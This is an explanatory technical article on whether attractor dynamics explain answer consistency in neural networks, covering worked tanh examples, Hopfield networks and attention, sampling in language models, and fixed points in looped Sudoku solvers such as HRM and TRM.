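# Attractor Basins as an Account of Consistency in Neural Network Reasoning

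## What an attractor is and how to test for one in a neural network

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a process approaches from a range of starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. The term comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, the study of processes that apply a rule repeatedly. For example, a pendulum slowed by friction ends up hanging straight down from almost any starting position, and returns there after a light push. Neuroscientists have used attractors for about four decades to explain how networks of neurons hold a memory. Some AI researchers now use them to describe reasoning in artificial neural networks, including large language models.

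Much of the interest in attractors is in whether they explain consistency. A language model often gives the same answer when someone repeats a question, rewords it or lets the model compute for longer. An attractor would explain this, since reasoning that starts in different places would settle into the same state. A simpler explanation is that the model may assign a high probability to one answer, so that repeated answers mostly agree even if the reasoning hasn't settled into any state. Telling these explanations apart requires exact definitions and tests.

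### A worked example

The state of a process is everything its next step depends on. The update rule is the function that turns the present state into the next one. Suppose the state is a single number x and the update rule is x → tanh(2x). This rule doubles x, then applies the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that maps any number to one between −1 and 1. It describes about the smallest possible neural network, a single artificial neuron that receives its own output as input.

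Starting from 0.1, the process moves through 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936 and 0.954, then rises slowly to 0.9575 and stays there. A sequence of states like this is called a trajectory. The number 0.9575 is a fixed point, a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. Starting from −0.1, the process takes the same values with the sign reversed and ends at −0.9575. Zero is also a fixed point, because tanh(0) = 0, but the process moves away from zero if it starts even slightly to either side.

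Both 0.9575 and −0.9575 are attractors. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it, so here the positive numbers form one basin and the negative numbers the other, with zero as the boundary. In a disturbance test, a process pushed from 0.9575 down to 0.5 stays in the positive basin and climbs back through 0.762 and 0.909. If it is pushed down to −0.05, it crosses the boundary and ends at −0.9575.

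Each step multiplies a small disturbance from a fixed point by the slope of the update rule there, so the slope determines how fast the state returns. For this rule the slope is 2(1 − tanh²(2x)). At a fixed point tanh(2x) equals x, so the slope is 2(1 − x²). At 0.9575 the slope is about 0.166, so a disturbance shrinks about sixfold per step. At zero the slope is 2, so a disturbance doubles per step.

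The Lyapunov exponent measures the same thing, averaged over a whole trajectory. If two trajectories start a small distance d apart, their distance after t steps is roughly d·e^(λt), where λ is the exponent. Near either attractor, λ is the natural logarithm of 0.166, or about −1.79, which is negative, so neighbouring trajectories approach each other. At zero, λ is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, and neighbouring trajectories separate. A process that stays within bounds but has a positive exponent is chaotic.

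An attractor can also be a limit cycle, a set of several states that a process visits in turn, over and over. For example, with the rule x → −tanh(2x), a process that starts at 0.1 moves to −0.197, then 0.375, then −0.636, and eventually settles into alternating between 0.9575 and −0.9575.

A saddle point is a fixed point that attracts trajectories along some directions and repels them along others, so a system needs at least two variables to have one. Let x follow tanh(2x) as before, and let a second variable y halve at every step. The point (0, 0) is then a saddle. Starting from x = 0.000001 and y = 1, both variables are close to 0.001 after ten steps, and anyone who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the process had settled at zero. After another ten steps, x has passed 0.7 and is approaching 0.9575.

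A common measurement, the fixed-point residual, is how far one more application of the update rule would move the state. At the tenth step the residual is about 0.001. A small residual suggests that a fixed point is near, but doesn't show whether that point is an attractor or a saddle. Telling the two apart requires disturbing the state or running the update rule for longer.

### How a transformer produces text

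Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token in the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones, and a feed-forward block transforms each vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

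After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A token with score s then gets a probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%. Always choosing the highest-scoring token is called greedy decoding.

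The program then draws a token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The context is the text that the model can take into account at one time, and the context window is its maximum length. Many models write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, in the same kind of text before they answer.

### Four things that can be iterated

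"The model settles into an attractor" can mean several different things, depending on which process someone has in mind.

One candidate is the passage through the layers. Each layer acts on the previous layer's output, so a token's hidden state traces a path. But each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at each step, and a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged may change at layer 11. The path also ends after a fixed number of layers. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed small disturbances through the layers of a transformer. The disturbances grew in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. This shrinkage need not mean that there is an attractor. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, point out that a single pass through a network that compresses its input into fewer dimensions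 will also erase most disturbances.

A looped model fits the definitions much better. It applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its hidden state, so the rule stays the same and the experimenter can run it for any number of steps. Fixed points and residuals then have the same meaning as they do for tanh(2x). The residual test also works on feedback loops inside other designs. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to a network that refines a whole passage from noise in many steps and receives its own previous estimate as an extra input. The researchers held everything constant except a reduced form of that feedback and applied the resulting frozen rule 200 times. The average residual, relative to the size of the state, fell from 0.116 to about 0.00009, which is good evidence that the frozen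 rule has a fixed point. In actual generation, the noisy passage changes at every step, so the fixed point can move before the process reaches it.

The third process is token generation. The network is the same at every step, but the state is the whole context, which grows by one token each time. Tracking only the hidden state of the newest token gives a partial view. That vector yields the next-token probabilities, but attention also draws on the vectors of all the earlier tokens.

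An experiment by Jaca and colleagues shows how misleading it can be to look only at the newest hidden state. They ran a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters under greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, and shifted the prompt's vectors by a tiny amount. In about 90% of cases, the disturbed and undisturbed runs began with the same tokens. The distance between their newest hidden states could even shrink, which gives a negative Lyapunov exponent for that stretch and looks like a return to the original path. But the disturbance remained in the context, and once one token differed, the two texts quickly diverged. When the researchers limited attention to a window of moderate length, the disturbed prompt dropped out of the window before any token had changed, and the runs never diverged.

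Jaca and colleagues interpret their results as signs of chaos. The sensitivity to small changes is clear enough in the one model whose generated texts they studied. Their estimate of the Lyapunov exponent is less reliable, because the runs separated in jumps and an exponential curve fitted the distances poorly. Jaca and colleagues themselves conclude that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate.

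Finally, one can iterate whole texts by feeding a model's output back to it as the next input. The update rule then consists of the model and the procedure that builds the next input, which the experimenter chooses. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, compared several such procedures in loops of 30 steps, mainly with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. In "append" loops, each output is added to a growing transcript, and in "replace" loops it replaces the previous text. The apparent sensitivity of replace loops to foreign text came mostly from the procedure, not the model. When the inserted text became the next state, nearly every insertion changed where the loop ended. When Kaplanski showed the model the same text but kept the model's own output as the state, only 12% to 32% of the runs ended elsewhere.

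### What sampling does to basins

In the tanh example, starting at 0.1 always leads to 0.9575. Sampling removes this certainty, because an improbable token can divert the text at any step.

Suppose that every token always has a probability above zero and that the context window holds at most K tokens. Then any full window can be replaced by any other within K steps, since there is some chance, however small, of drawing exactly the tokens needed. No region of texts can therefore trap the process for ever. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) formalises this argument. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on the present one, and a language model with a finite vocabulary and a finite window is such a chain, with an enormous but finite number of states. The paper proves that this chain has a single stationary distribution, which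 gives a long-run probability for each possible window. These probabilities do not depend on the prompt, so if the model ran long enough, the prompt would stop affecting its output.

The time a model takes to reach its stationary distribution can depend heavily on temperature. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on zeros and ones, with a window of three tokens. It reached its stationary distribution after 30 steps at temperature 2 and after 300 at temperature 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2. Their proof gives no useful time limit for real models, because the convergence speed it guarantees depends on the probability of the least likely window the model could produce in K steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, the number of possible windows has about 4,700 digits, and the probability of the least likely one is at most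 one divided by that number.

Sampling adds randomness that can move a model out of a strict basin, so the definition has to be loosened to a region where the model stays for a long time. Khona and Fiete describe attractors in the brain in the same way. The system flows towards certain states and stays near them for long periods, but the brain's unavoidable noise can eventually drive it out. For a language model, how long it must stay depends on the length of the answer. If the chance of leaving a region is 1 in 10,000 at each token, a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens will stay inside from start to finish about 90% of the time, so the region is effectively a basin for an answer of that length.

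Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, build a mathematical model on this idea, with whole statements rather than single tokens as its states. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect statements within a cluster. Hard steps, such as bringing in the right theorem, move between clusters and have a small probability, of order ε, so the process spends a long time in each cluster before it jumps. With K clusters (K is not the window here) of about M statements each, the expected time to reach a distant goal grows roughly as KM/ε, so halving the probability of hard steps doubles that time. These theorems assume the cluster structure, and whether a real model's reasoning has it is an empirical question.

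The rule that nothing traps the process forever has two common exceptions. Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which sets the probabilities of those tokens to exactly zero. Greedy decoding keeps only the most likely token. Once a fixed-length window is full, greedy decoding must eventually reach a window that has occurred before, and it then repeats the same cycle forever. Strict basins therefore exist under greedy decoding, but similar prompts don't necessarily lie in the same one.

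### Kinds of consistency

Consistency can mean agreement across repeated samples, across reworded prompts, across different starting states, after extra computation, or between different models. Repeated samples share a starting point and differ only in their random draws. Rewording the prompt changes the starting point. Some looped models begin from a random hidden state, so researchers can change the starting state without changing the question. Running extra computation tests whether the answer stays the same once it has appeared. Separate models have different update rules, and usually different hidden states, so they cannot literally share a basin.

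The measurements differ too. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 42 models each gave 20 responses to each of 150 prompts, which consisted of 30 queries in five wordings. Semantic similarity averaged 0.821 between responses to the same wording and 0.781 between responses to different wordings. The two figures are close, but the requests were open-ended, and similarity of meaning is a lenient standard. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of questions that people find easy, applies a stricter standard, requiring a model to succeed both on repeated calls and on variants of the same question.

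Wording matters more when a question has one right answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions, along with paraphrases they had checked for equivalence. They used deterministic decoding, so sampling could not cause any differences. Average accuracy typically changed by only 0 to 5 percentage points, but up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results. For the factual questions, the researchers compared grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted), so two different wrong answers counted as agreement. The true rate of disagreement on those questions may well be higher.

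A consistent answer is not necessarily correct. In the tanh example, 0.9575 is no better an answer than −0.9575. An attractor that corresponds to a wrong answer is called a spurious attractor, and a process returns to it just as reliably as to a correct one. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found several models that were highly consistent across paraphrases, though often with low accuracy. Consistency and correctness are still somewhat related. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) examines the idea that correct responses to a question tend to resemble one another more than wrong ones do. Majority voting, which takes the most frequent of many sampled answers, relies on the same tendency, so it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

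### Four tests

The word "attractor" is easy to apply to anything that repeats or persists. Four tests help to decide whether it has earned its place.

Testing for an attractor first requires defining a complete state and an update rule. A state is complete if any two runs that share it have the same future or, under sampling, the same probabilities for every future. The whole context meets this condition, but the hidden state of the newest token generally does not. A simplified state can still be acceptable. Khona and Fiete note that neuroscientists often describe a circuit by the firing rates of its cells and ignore the chemistry inside them, which is reasonable as long as the rates are enough to predict what the circuit does next.

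The process must also return after a disturbance. *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture*, a paper on the effects of early-life stress, notes that persistence alone does not establish an attractor. It takes as its standard an experiment on mice by Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), reported in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Recordings from the hypothalamus had suggested a line attractor, a continuous row of resting states, which seemed to track how aggressive the animal was. The recordings could not rule out that these cells merely passed on a slow signal from elsewhere, so the researchers used light to activate five chosen neurons at a time. Pushes along the line added up from one pulse to the next and persisted, while activity pushed away from the line returned close to where it had been. When the researchers first moved the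 activity along the line and then pushed it sideways, it went back to the new position, not the original one.

A disturbance test on a language model needs a comparison with undisturbed runs. In the append loops that Kaplanski studied, two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different groups of texts about 35% of the time. Inserting text raised that rate to at most about 67%. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs left their original group after a 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end. When the loop kept its full history and the insertion was 1,500 tokens, the figure was 75% to 80%. How stable the loop appears therefore depends on how much earlier text it keeps.

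Many different starting states should lead to the same end state, and it should be possible to locate the boundary between basins. Without the second requirement, a rule that outputs 0.9575 whatever the state would pass the test, because it has no competing basins but still "returns" after every disturbance. In the tanh example, one can narrow down the boundary by trying starts between −0.1 and 0.1 and repeatedly halving the interval. Neural networks are harder to test because their input usually remains present throughout. A chain of thought keeps the question in its context, so a model that recovers from a misleading sentence may have worked out the answer again from the question. Khona and Fiete recommend testing for attractors when outside cues are weak or absent, and they consider it essential that the same states persist across a wide range of conditions.

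Lastly, the account should predict something that the answer distribution, meaning the probability of each possible answer to a prompt, does not predict alone. If a model answers "12" with a probability of 90% and "15" with a probability of 10%, two independent samples will agree 82% of the time, and no attractor is needed to explain that. If each run falls early into one of two basins, nearly all fresh continuations from the midpoint of a single run should give the same answer. If the choice stays open until the final token, the continuations should split 90 to 10 again. Continuations may also agree because the first half of the text already states the answer and they copy it. To distinguish copying from a return to the basin, one can change that statement and check whether the original answer comes back.

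## Hopfield networks and stored memories

A Hopfield network is a neural network that stores patterns as attractors. If it starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern, it updates its units until it settles, usually in the original. John Hopfield proposed it as a model of memory in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics partly for this work. The attractor account is exact here because the state and the update rule are fully specified and a short proof shows that the network must settle.

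### The update rule and the energy

The network has N units, and each unit sᵢ has the value 1 or −1. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but the arithmetic is simpler with ±1.) Every pair of units has a weight wᵢⱼ, which is the same in both directions, and no unit connects to itself. To update unit i, the network adds up the values of all the other units, each multiplied by its weight:

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

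The unit becomes 1 if this sum is positive and −1 if it is negative, and keeps its value if the sum is zero. Units update one at a time, in random order.

To store a single pattern ξ, one sets the weight between units i and j to wᵢⱼ = ξᵢξⱼ, which is 1 if the two units agree in the pattern and −1 if they differ. To store several patterns, one adds up these products over all the patterns. This is called a Hebbian rule after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together.

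Hopfield gave every state a number, its energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

The sum counts each pair twice, and the two weights are equal, so the terms that contain sᵢ add up to −sᵢhᵢ. If an update changes sᵢ, the old value had the opposite sign to hᵢ and the new value has the same sign, so the energy falls by 2|hᵢ|. If the update changes nothing, the energy stays the same. Since every change lowers the energy and there are only 2ᴺ states, the network must eventually stop changing, and the state it stops in is a fixed point.

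The proof depends on updating the units one at a time. Suppose two units with a weight of 1 between them start at 1 and −1. If one updates first, it copies the other and they agree from then on. If both update at once, they swap values forever, which is a limit cycle. The proof also depends on symmetric weights. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 units with random weights that differed in the two directions between each pair of units. They usually still settled, but some fell into a simple cycle or wandered chaotically within a small region.

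### A five-unit example

Let the stored pattern be (1, 1, −1, −1, 1). All ten pairs of units match their weights, so the energy is −10. Flipping the third unit gives (1, 1, 1, −1, 1). Four pairs now conflict with their weights and six still match, so the energy rises to −2. When the third unit next updates, its sum is −4, so it returns to −1 and the energy drops back to −10. Updating any of the other units first makes no difference, because each one's sum still has the same sign as its current value.

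The network also repairs two flipped units, but not three. Starting from (−1, −1, 1, −1, 1), where the first three units are flipped, the fourth unit has a sum of 2 and the fifth a sum of −2, so both change sign. The first three have sums of zero, so they keep their values. Once the fourth or fifth unit changes, their sums have the same signs as those values. The network ends at (−1, −1, 1, 1, −1), the stored pattern with every sign reversed.

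Nobody stored this reversed pattern, so it is a spurious attractor. Its energy is also −10, because reversing every unit leaves each product sᵢsⱼ unchanged. The 32 possible states divide equally between the two basins.

Storing more patterns creates other spurious attractors. Some blend three patterns, with each unit taking the value that at least two of the three share. Hopfield stored five random patterns in 30-unit networks and started the networks from random states. About 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or its reversal, 5% ended very close to one, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Looped Sudoku solvers can also settle in wrong states. Hopfield also measured the basins. The network reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time when the starting state differed from that memory in at most five units, but only about 20% of the time when it differed in 12.

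### The storage limit

Patterns interfere because they share the same weights. When the network is in one of P stored patterns, that pattern contributes about N to each unit's sum, with the correct sign. The other patterns contribute random amounts that typically total about √(PN). The risk of error therefore depends on the ratio of P to N.

In Hopfield's networks of 100 units, five stored patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half the memories led to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to quite different states. He estimated that a network of N units can store about 0.15N patterns. For large networks, *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) gives a limit of 0.1379N, or 137 patterns for 1,000 units, if a few wrong units are acceptable. Beyond that limit, the probability that a unit is wrong jumps to one half, so the final state is noise.

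*High-Capacity Quantum Associative Memories* (2015) attributes this collapse to a proliferation of spurious memories. Between about 0.051N stored memories and the limit, the network can still retrieve its memories, but the states with the lowest energy are spurious, so a lower energy doesn't necessarily mean a better answer.

A network can briefly recall a stored pattern that is no longer an attractor. Clark (2025), in *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, analysed very large networks with graded rather than two-valued units. Above the limit, a network that starts near a stored pattern can still come very close to it before moving away, because the dynamics remain slow where the basin used to be. Someone who read the output at that point could mistake the pattern for an attractor. Hopfield had noticed a related effect when he stored 500 patterns in 100 units. None of the patterns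 was stable, but the network still tended to change more slowly at first when it started from a stored pattern than from an unfamiliar one.

### Modern Hopfield networks and attention

In 2016 Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield raised the storage limit by changing the energy. The overlap between a state and a pattern is the sum of the products ξᵢsᵢ, and the original energy is, apart from constants, minus the sum of the squared overlaps. Dense associative memories, also called modern Hopfield networks, replace the square with a function that grows faster. With 100 units, a pattern's overlap with itself is 100, while its overlap with a random pattern is typically about 10. Squaring these overlaps gives a ratio of 100 to 1, and taking the fourth power gives 10,000 to 1, so the other patterns interfere far less.

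With the n-th power, capacity grows in proportion to Nⁿ⁻¹, according to the summary in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020). An exponential function allows 2^(N/2) patterns, but at that load the basins shrink to nothing and the network can no longer correct errors. Clark notes, however, that one can rewrite a power-law network with ordinary pairwise connections by adding a unit for each stored pattern, and the capacity is then again proportional to the total number of units.

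Ramsauer and colleagues extended the model to continuous vectors. If the stored patterns are x₁, x₂ and so on, and the state is s, their update rule is

s → Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to e^(β xᵢ·s)

The new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns, and the patterns most similar to the old state get the most weight. A larger β gives those patterns even more weight. With two stored patterns, 1 and −1, and β = 2, the rule becomes x → tanh(2x), as in the earlier example. The attractors at 0.9575 and −0.9575 are each one of the memories mixed with a little of the other. If β is below 1, the only attractor is zero, the average of both patterns.

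Attention performs the same calculation. It compares one token's vector, the query, with a set of vectors called keys, converts the similarities into weights, and uses the weights to average another set of vectors, called values. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) states that the match is exact when the layer has a single attention head, β is one divided by the square root of the vector length, and no learned matrices transform the vectors.

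A transformer layer takes only one such step, and the next layer has different weights, so the result doesn't support the claim that transformers reason by settling into attractors. Real layers also use learned projections, which usually make the values different from the keys. As *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) explains, the output is still a weighted lookup, but it need not be a step towards a fixed point of the energy. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, likewise note that untied weights violate an assumption behind the proof that energy always falls.

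Ramsauer and colleagues prove that a single update lands very close to the fixed point when the stored patterns are well separated, so the attractor view doesn't always require repeated updates. Similarly, tanh(10x) takes 0.5 to 0.9999 in one step. But in trained transformers, they found that attention heads in the early layers mostly averaged over all the patterns, and heads in higher layers averaged over subsets. An update that averages over all the patterns has only one fixed point, so it has no competing basins.

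Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, studied a case in which attention closely matches a Hopfield network. They trained a single attention layer to clean up a noisy vector, given 500 clean examples from the same source. The learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity, so the layer performed one downhill step on a Hopfield-style energy. This step gave a nearly optimal estimate, but repeating it could make the estimate worse by moving it to a distant minimum that no longer depended on the noisy vector.

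The tanh rule shows why. Suppose the true value is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and noise with a variance of 0.5 turns it into a reading of 0.1. The probability that the true value is 1 is then about 60%. One step of the rule gives tanh(0.2), or 0.197, which is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Repeating the step until the value settles gives 0.9575, which would be a good estimate only if the true value were almost certainly 1.

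The energy view can still be useful for designing networks, even if their layers don't settle. Masumura and Taki let attention scores carry over from layer to layer, following the full Hopfield equations. In a small GPT-2 model, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 22.87 to 20.70. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) extends the energy view to feed-forward blocks, but again with a single downhill step per block.

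### Finding fixed points in trained networks

Hopfield's rule puts attractors at chosen patterns. Ordinary training gives no such guarantee, so researchers have to search for them. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, developed a method for recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back as input. They defined

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

where F(x) is the speed and direction in which the state x is moving. For a network that moves in discrete steps, F(x) is the change one step makes, so q is half the square of the fixed-point residual. It is zero only at a fixed point. Starting from many states that the network visits in normal use, an optimiser adjusts x to make q as small as possible. This also finds saddle points, which are hard to find by running the network because it moves away from them. The researchers then calculate whether small disturbances grow or shrink in each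 direction around the point.

They tried this on a network of 1,000 units trained to remember three bits. For each bit, the network had to hold the sign of the last pulse it received on that bit's input. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. When the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse that should flip one bit, the trajectory passed closer and closer to a saddle and then crossed into the other basin. This is strong evidence because it ties the attractors to the task and locates a boundary between them.

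A second network, trained to average its last two inputs, worked without a true attractor for each memory. It held the two numbers on a surface of slow points, where the state drifted so slowly that it hardly mattered during a trial of about 30 seconds. The drift became clear in runs of 1,000 seconds. For many tasks, a slow region works as well as an attractor. Sussillo and Barak chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on more complex ones.

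### What neuroscientists count as evidence

A network can recover a memory from a damaged cue without an attractor. Khona and Fiete point out that a few feedforward steps are enough, whereas holding a state after its input has gone requires recurrent dynamics. Their decisive test, described earlier, is therefore whether the same states persist across conditions. Wiring that matches an attractor model adds support. In networks that track a changing quantity, such as direction, equal changes in that quantity should also move the activity equal distances.

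The head-direction system, the brain's compass, meets this standard best. In mammals, the patterns of activity across several thousand head-direction cells form a ring, and each position on the ring stands for a direction. Activity that strays from the ring returns to it, and the same ring appears in REM sleep, when the animal isn't sensing its heading. In flies, researchers have traced the wiring of a similar circuit, and the wiring matches the proposed attractor model.

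A premotor area in mice is one of the better examples of separate attractors, which are closer to the idea of competing answers. While a mouse waits to make one of two responses, activity in this area moves towards one of two states. After a disturbance, the activity either recovers or jumps to the other state, and after a jump the mouse makes the wrong response. The states are similar whether the cue comes through one sense or another, which Khona and Fiete count as a partial test of persistence across conditions. They consider the evidence less direct for brain circuits with many separate attractors, as in Hopfield's model, than for those with continuous attractors such as the ring.

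Artificial networks are easier to test in most respects, because researchers can read and change every variable. The main exception is when an input stays present throughout. Sussillo and Barak faced this problem with a network that produced waves at a frequency set by a constant input. The network's fixed points existed only while that input was present, so they held it constant while searching for them. Researchers can do the same with a network solving a puzzle by keeping the puzzle fixed, changing only the internal state, and checking whether different starting states lead to different stable answers.

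## Looped Sudoku solvers and their correct and wrong resting states

A looped Sudoku solver is a small neural network that fills in a puzzle by applying the same layers many times. Each puzzle has only one right answer, so researchers can easily tell whether the solver has come to rest in a correct or wrong state.

### How a looped solver works

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, each of which is blank or holds a digit. The solver first turns every cell into a vector, and these vectors together form the input x. It also keeps a state z, with one vector for each cell. The vectors are typically 512 numbers long, so the state contains more than 40,000 numbers. The solver then repeats the update

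z → f(z; x)

where f is a short stack of layers. The puzzle x enters at every step, so the clues remain available, although nothing forces the solver to keep them in its answer. After the last step, an output layer scores each digit in each cell, and the highest-scoring digits make up the completed grid. Researchers usually report exact accuracy, which counts a puzzle as solved only if all 81 cells are right.

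For a given puzzle, z is the solver's complete state, so starting a run from a state near z is equivalent to disturbing a run that has reached z. A deterministic solver that always starts from the same z will therefore give the same answer every time, whether or not it has attractors. Agreement between runs is informative only if the starting state or the form of the puzzle varies.

The best-known solver of this kind is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced it along with Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard puzzles on which a conventional solving program has to guess and backtrack an average of 22 times per puzzle. After training on 1,000 of these puzzles and shuffled copies of them, HRM solved 55.0% of about 423,000 others.

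HRM has a fast state and a slow state, and it decodes its answer from the slow one. A fixed schedule of updates to both, called a segment, corresponds to f, and HRM runs up to 16 segments. The two speeds don't seem essential. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found that a looped transformer with a single state solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced in *Less is More*, uses one two-layer network with 5 million parameters and solves 87.4% of puzzles.

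### Why HRM's training assumes a fixed point

Training changes the weights to reduce the error in the answer. The usual method works backwards through every step that led to the answer, so it must store all the intermediate states. Wang and colleagues avoided storing them by using a shortcut based on fixed points.

Suppose z* is a fixed point, so z* = f(z*; x). If a weight θ changes slightly, the fixed point moves at the rate

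dz*/dθ = (∂f/∂θ) / (1 − J)

where ∂f/∂θ is the weight's direct effect on a single step and J is the slope of f at the fixed point. (When the state consists of many numbers, J is a matrix and the division becomes a matrix inverse.) The formula needs only the final state, however long the run was. HRM's training simplifies it further by treating J as zero, which leaves just the direct effect.

The rule z → tanh(wz) illustrates this error. With w = 2, the fixed point is 0.9575 and J is 0.166. The direct effect of w is about 0.080, while the fixed point moves by 0.096 per unit change in w. The shortcut therefore gives the right direction but underestimates the size by about a sixth. The formula does not apply if the state is still moving when the backward step begins.

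The shortcut also implies that once z decodes to the correct grid, applying f again should leave z unchanged.

Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that HRM's states reach a fixed point in training, because HRM makes only four network calls before the part of the computation that the gradient covers. Wang and colleagues offered falling residuals as evidence of convergence, but their example used a much longer schedule than their experiments did, and its residuals still stayed clearly above zero. TRM reached 87.4% accuracy when the gradient covered a full cycle of seven calls, compared with 56.5% when it covered only the last part of the cycle. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried replacing the loop with a procedure that solves for the fixed point directly. This slowed training and gave worse results on new puzzles, and Jolicoeur-Martineau concluded that "converging to a fixed-point is not essential".

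That conclusion may depend on the implementation. The model in *Solve the Loop* (2026), which does train the loop as a fixed-point problem, solves 91.4% of Sudoku-Extreme. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) retrained two other fixed-point models on the same 1,000 puzzles with the same training budget. Their best checkpoints averaged 71.1% and 73.6%, against 88.3% for TRM. The model that averaged 71.1% comes from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) and stops looping once its state has converged. Its published accuracy is 94.2%, but with up to 35,000 network applications per puzzle, about 100 times as many as in the retrained comparison.

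### Failures on very easy puzzles

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested whether solved puzzles stay solved in HRM. On Sudoku-Extreme, once a run reached the right grid, later segments left it unchanged. Ren and Liu then blanked out a single row or cell in completed grids. On these very easy puzzles, HRM kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. In one run, it completed the missing row within two segments and then replaced the correct digits with wrong ones. Sometimes it never reached the correct grid, even with only one cell missing.

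Ren and Liu attribute HRM's failures on easy puzzles to training only on very hard ones, and to the shortcut, which trains each segment separately to jump straight to the solution. The model therefore had little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. When they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, the failures disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

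The 75% figure shows that HRM's stability on hard puzzles failed to extend to nearly complete grids, a type of puzzle it had never seen. The puzzle is part of the update rule, so a nearly complete grid gives HRM a different rule with different fixed points. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of HRM's solutions to hard puzzles are unstable. The stable grids on hard puzzles are still weaker evidence of fixed points than they seem, since many states decode to the same digits and the state may keep moving while the grid stays the same.

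### Four kinds of run

Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from one segment to the next. On an individual puzzle, however, the error drops quickly at first, stays flat for many segments, and then falls to zero in a single step. The average can still fall smoothly if, for example, each segment solves a tenth of the remaining puzzles.

Ren and Liu plotted the path of the state along the two directions in which it varied most, and sorted the runs into four kinds:

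- Trivial success: the state reaches the solution within the first few segments and stays there.
- Non-trivial success: the state lingers near a wrong point for many segments, then jumps away and reaches the solution almost at once.
- Trivial failure: the state wanders or oscillates without settling, and the error stays high.
- Non-trivial failure: the state settles at a fixed point that decodes to a wrong grid.

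For one puzzle of the second kind, they started HRM from many points in the plotted plane. The correct point and the wrong point each attracted the states around it, with a clear boundary between them. Runs that started on the correct side reached the solution in one or two segments, while those that started on the wrong side took much longer, by varying amounts, or never reached it. This is good evidence of competing basins, but only for one puzzle and in a two-dimensional slice of a very large space.

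The wrong point where the state lingers in a non-trivial success can't be an attractor. HRM's updates involve no randomness, so a run that had entered the basin of a wrong attractor would never leave it. The point is more likely to be a saddle point or part of a region where the state moves slowly. Some of the runs still stuck after 16 segments may also have been at such points.

STRM, a simplified version of TRM from Glass and colleagues, also has no randomness at test time. It solved 91.2% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles after 16 segments and 96.7% after 64, so at least 60% of the puzzles unsolved at segment 16 were not in a wrong basin and only needed more time. The proportion may differ for HRM.

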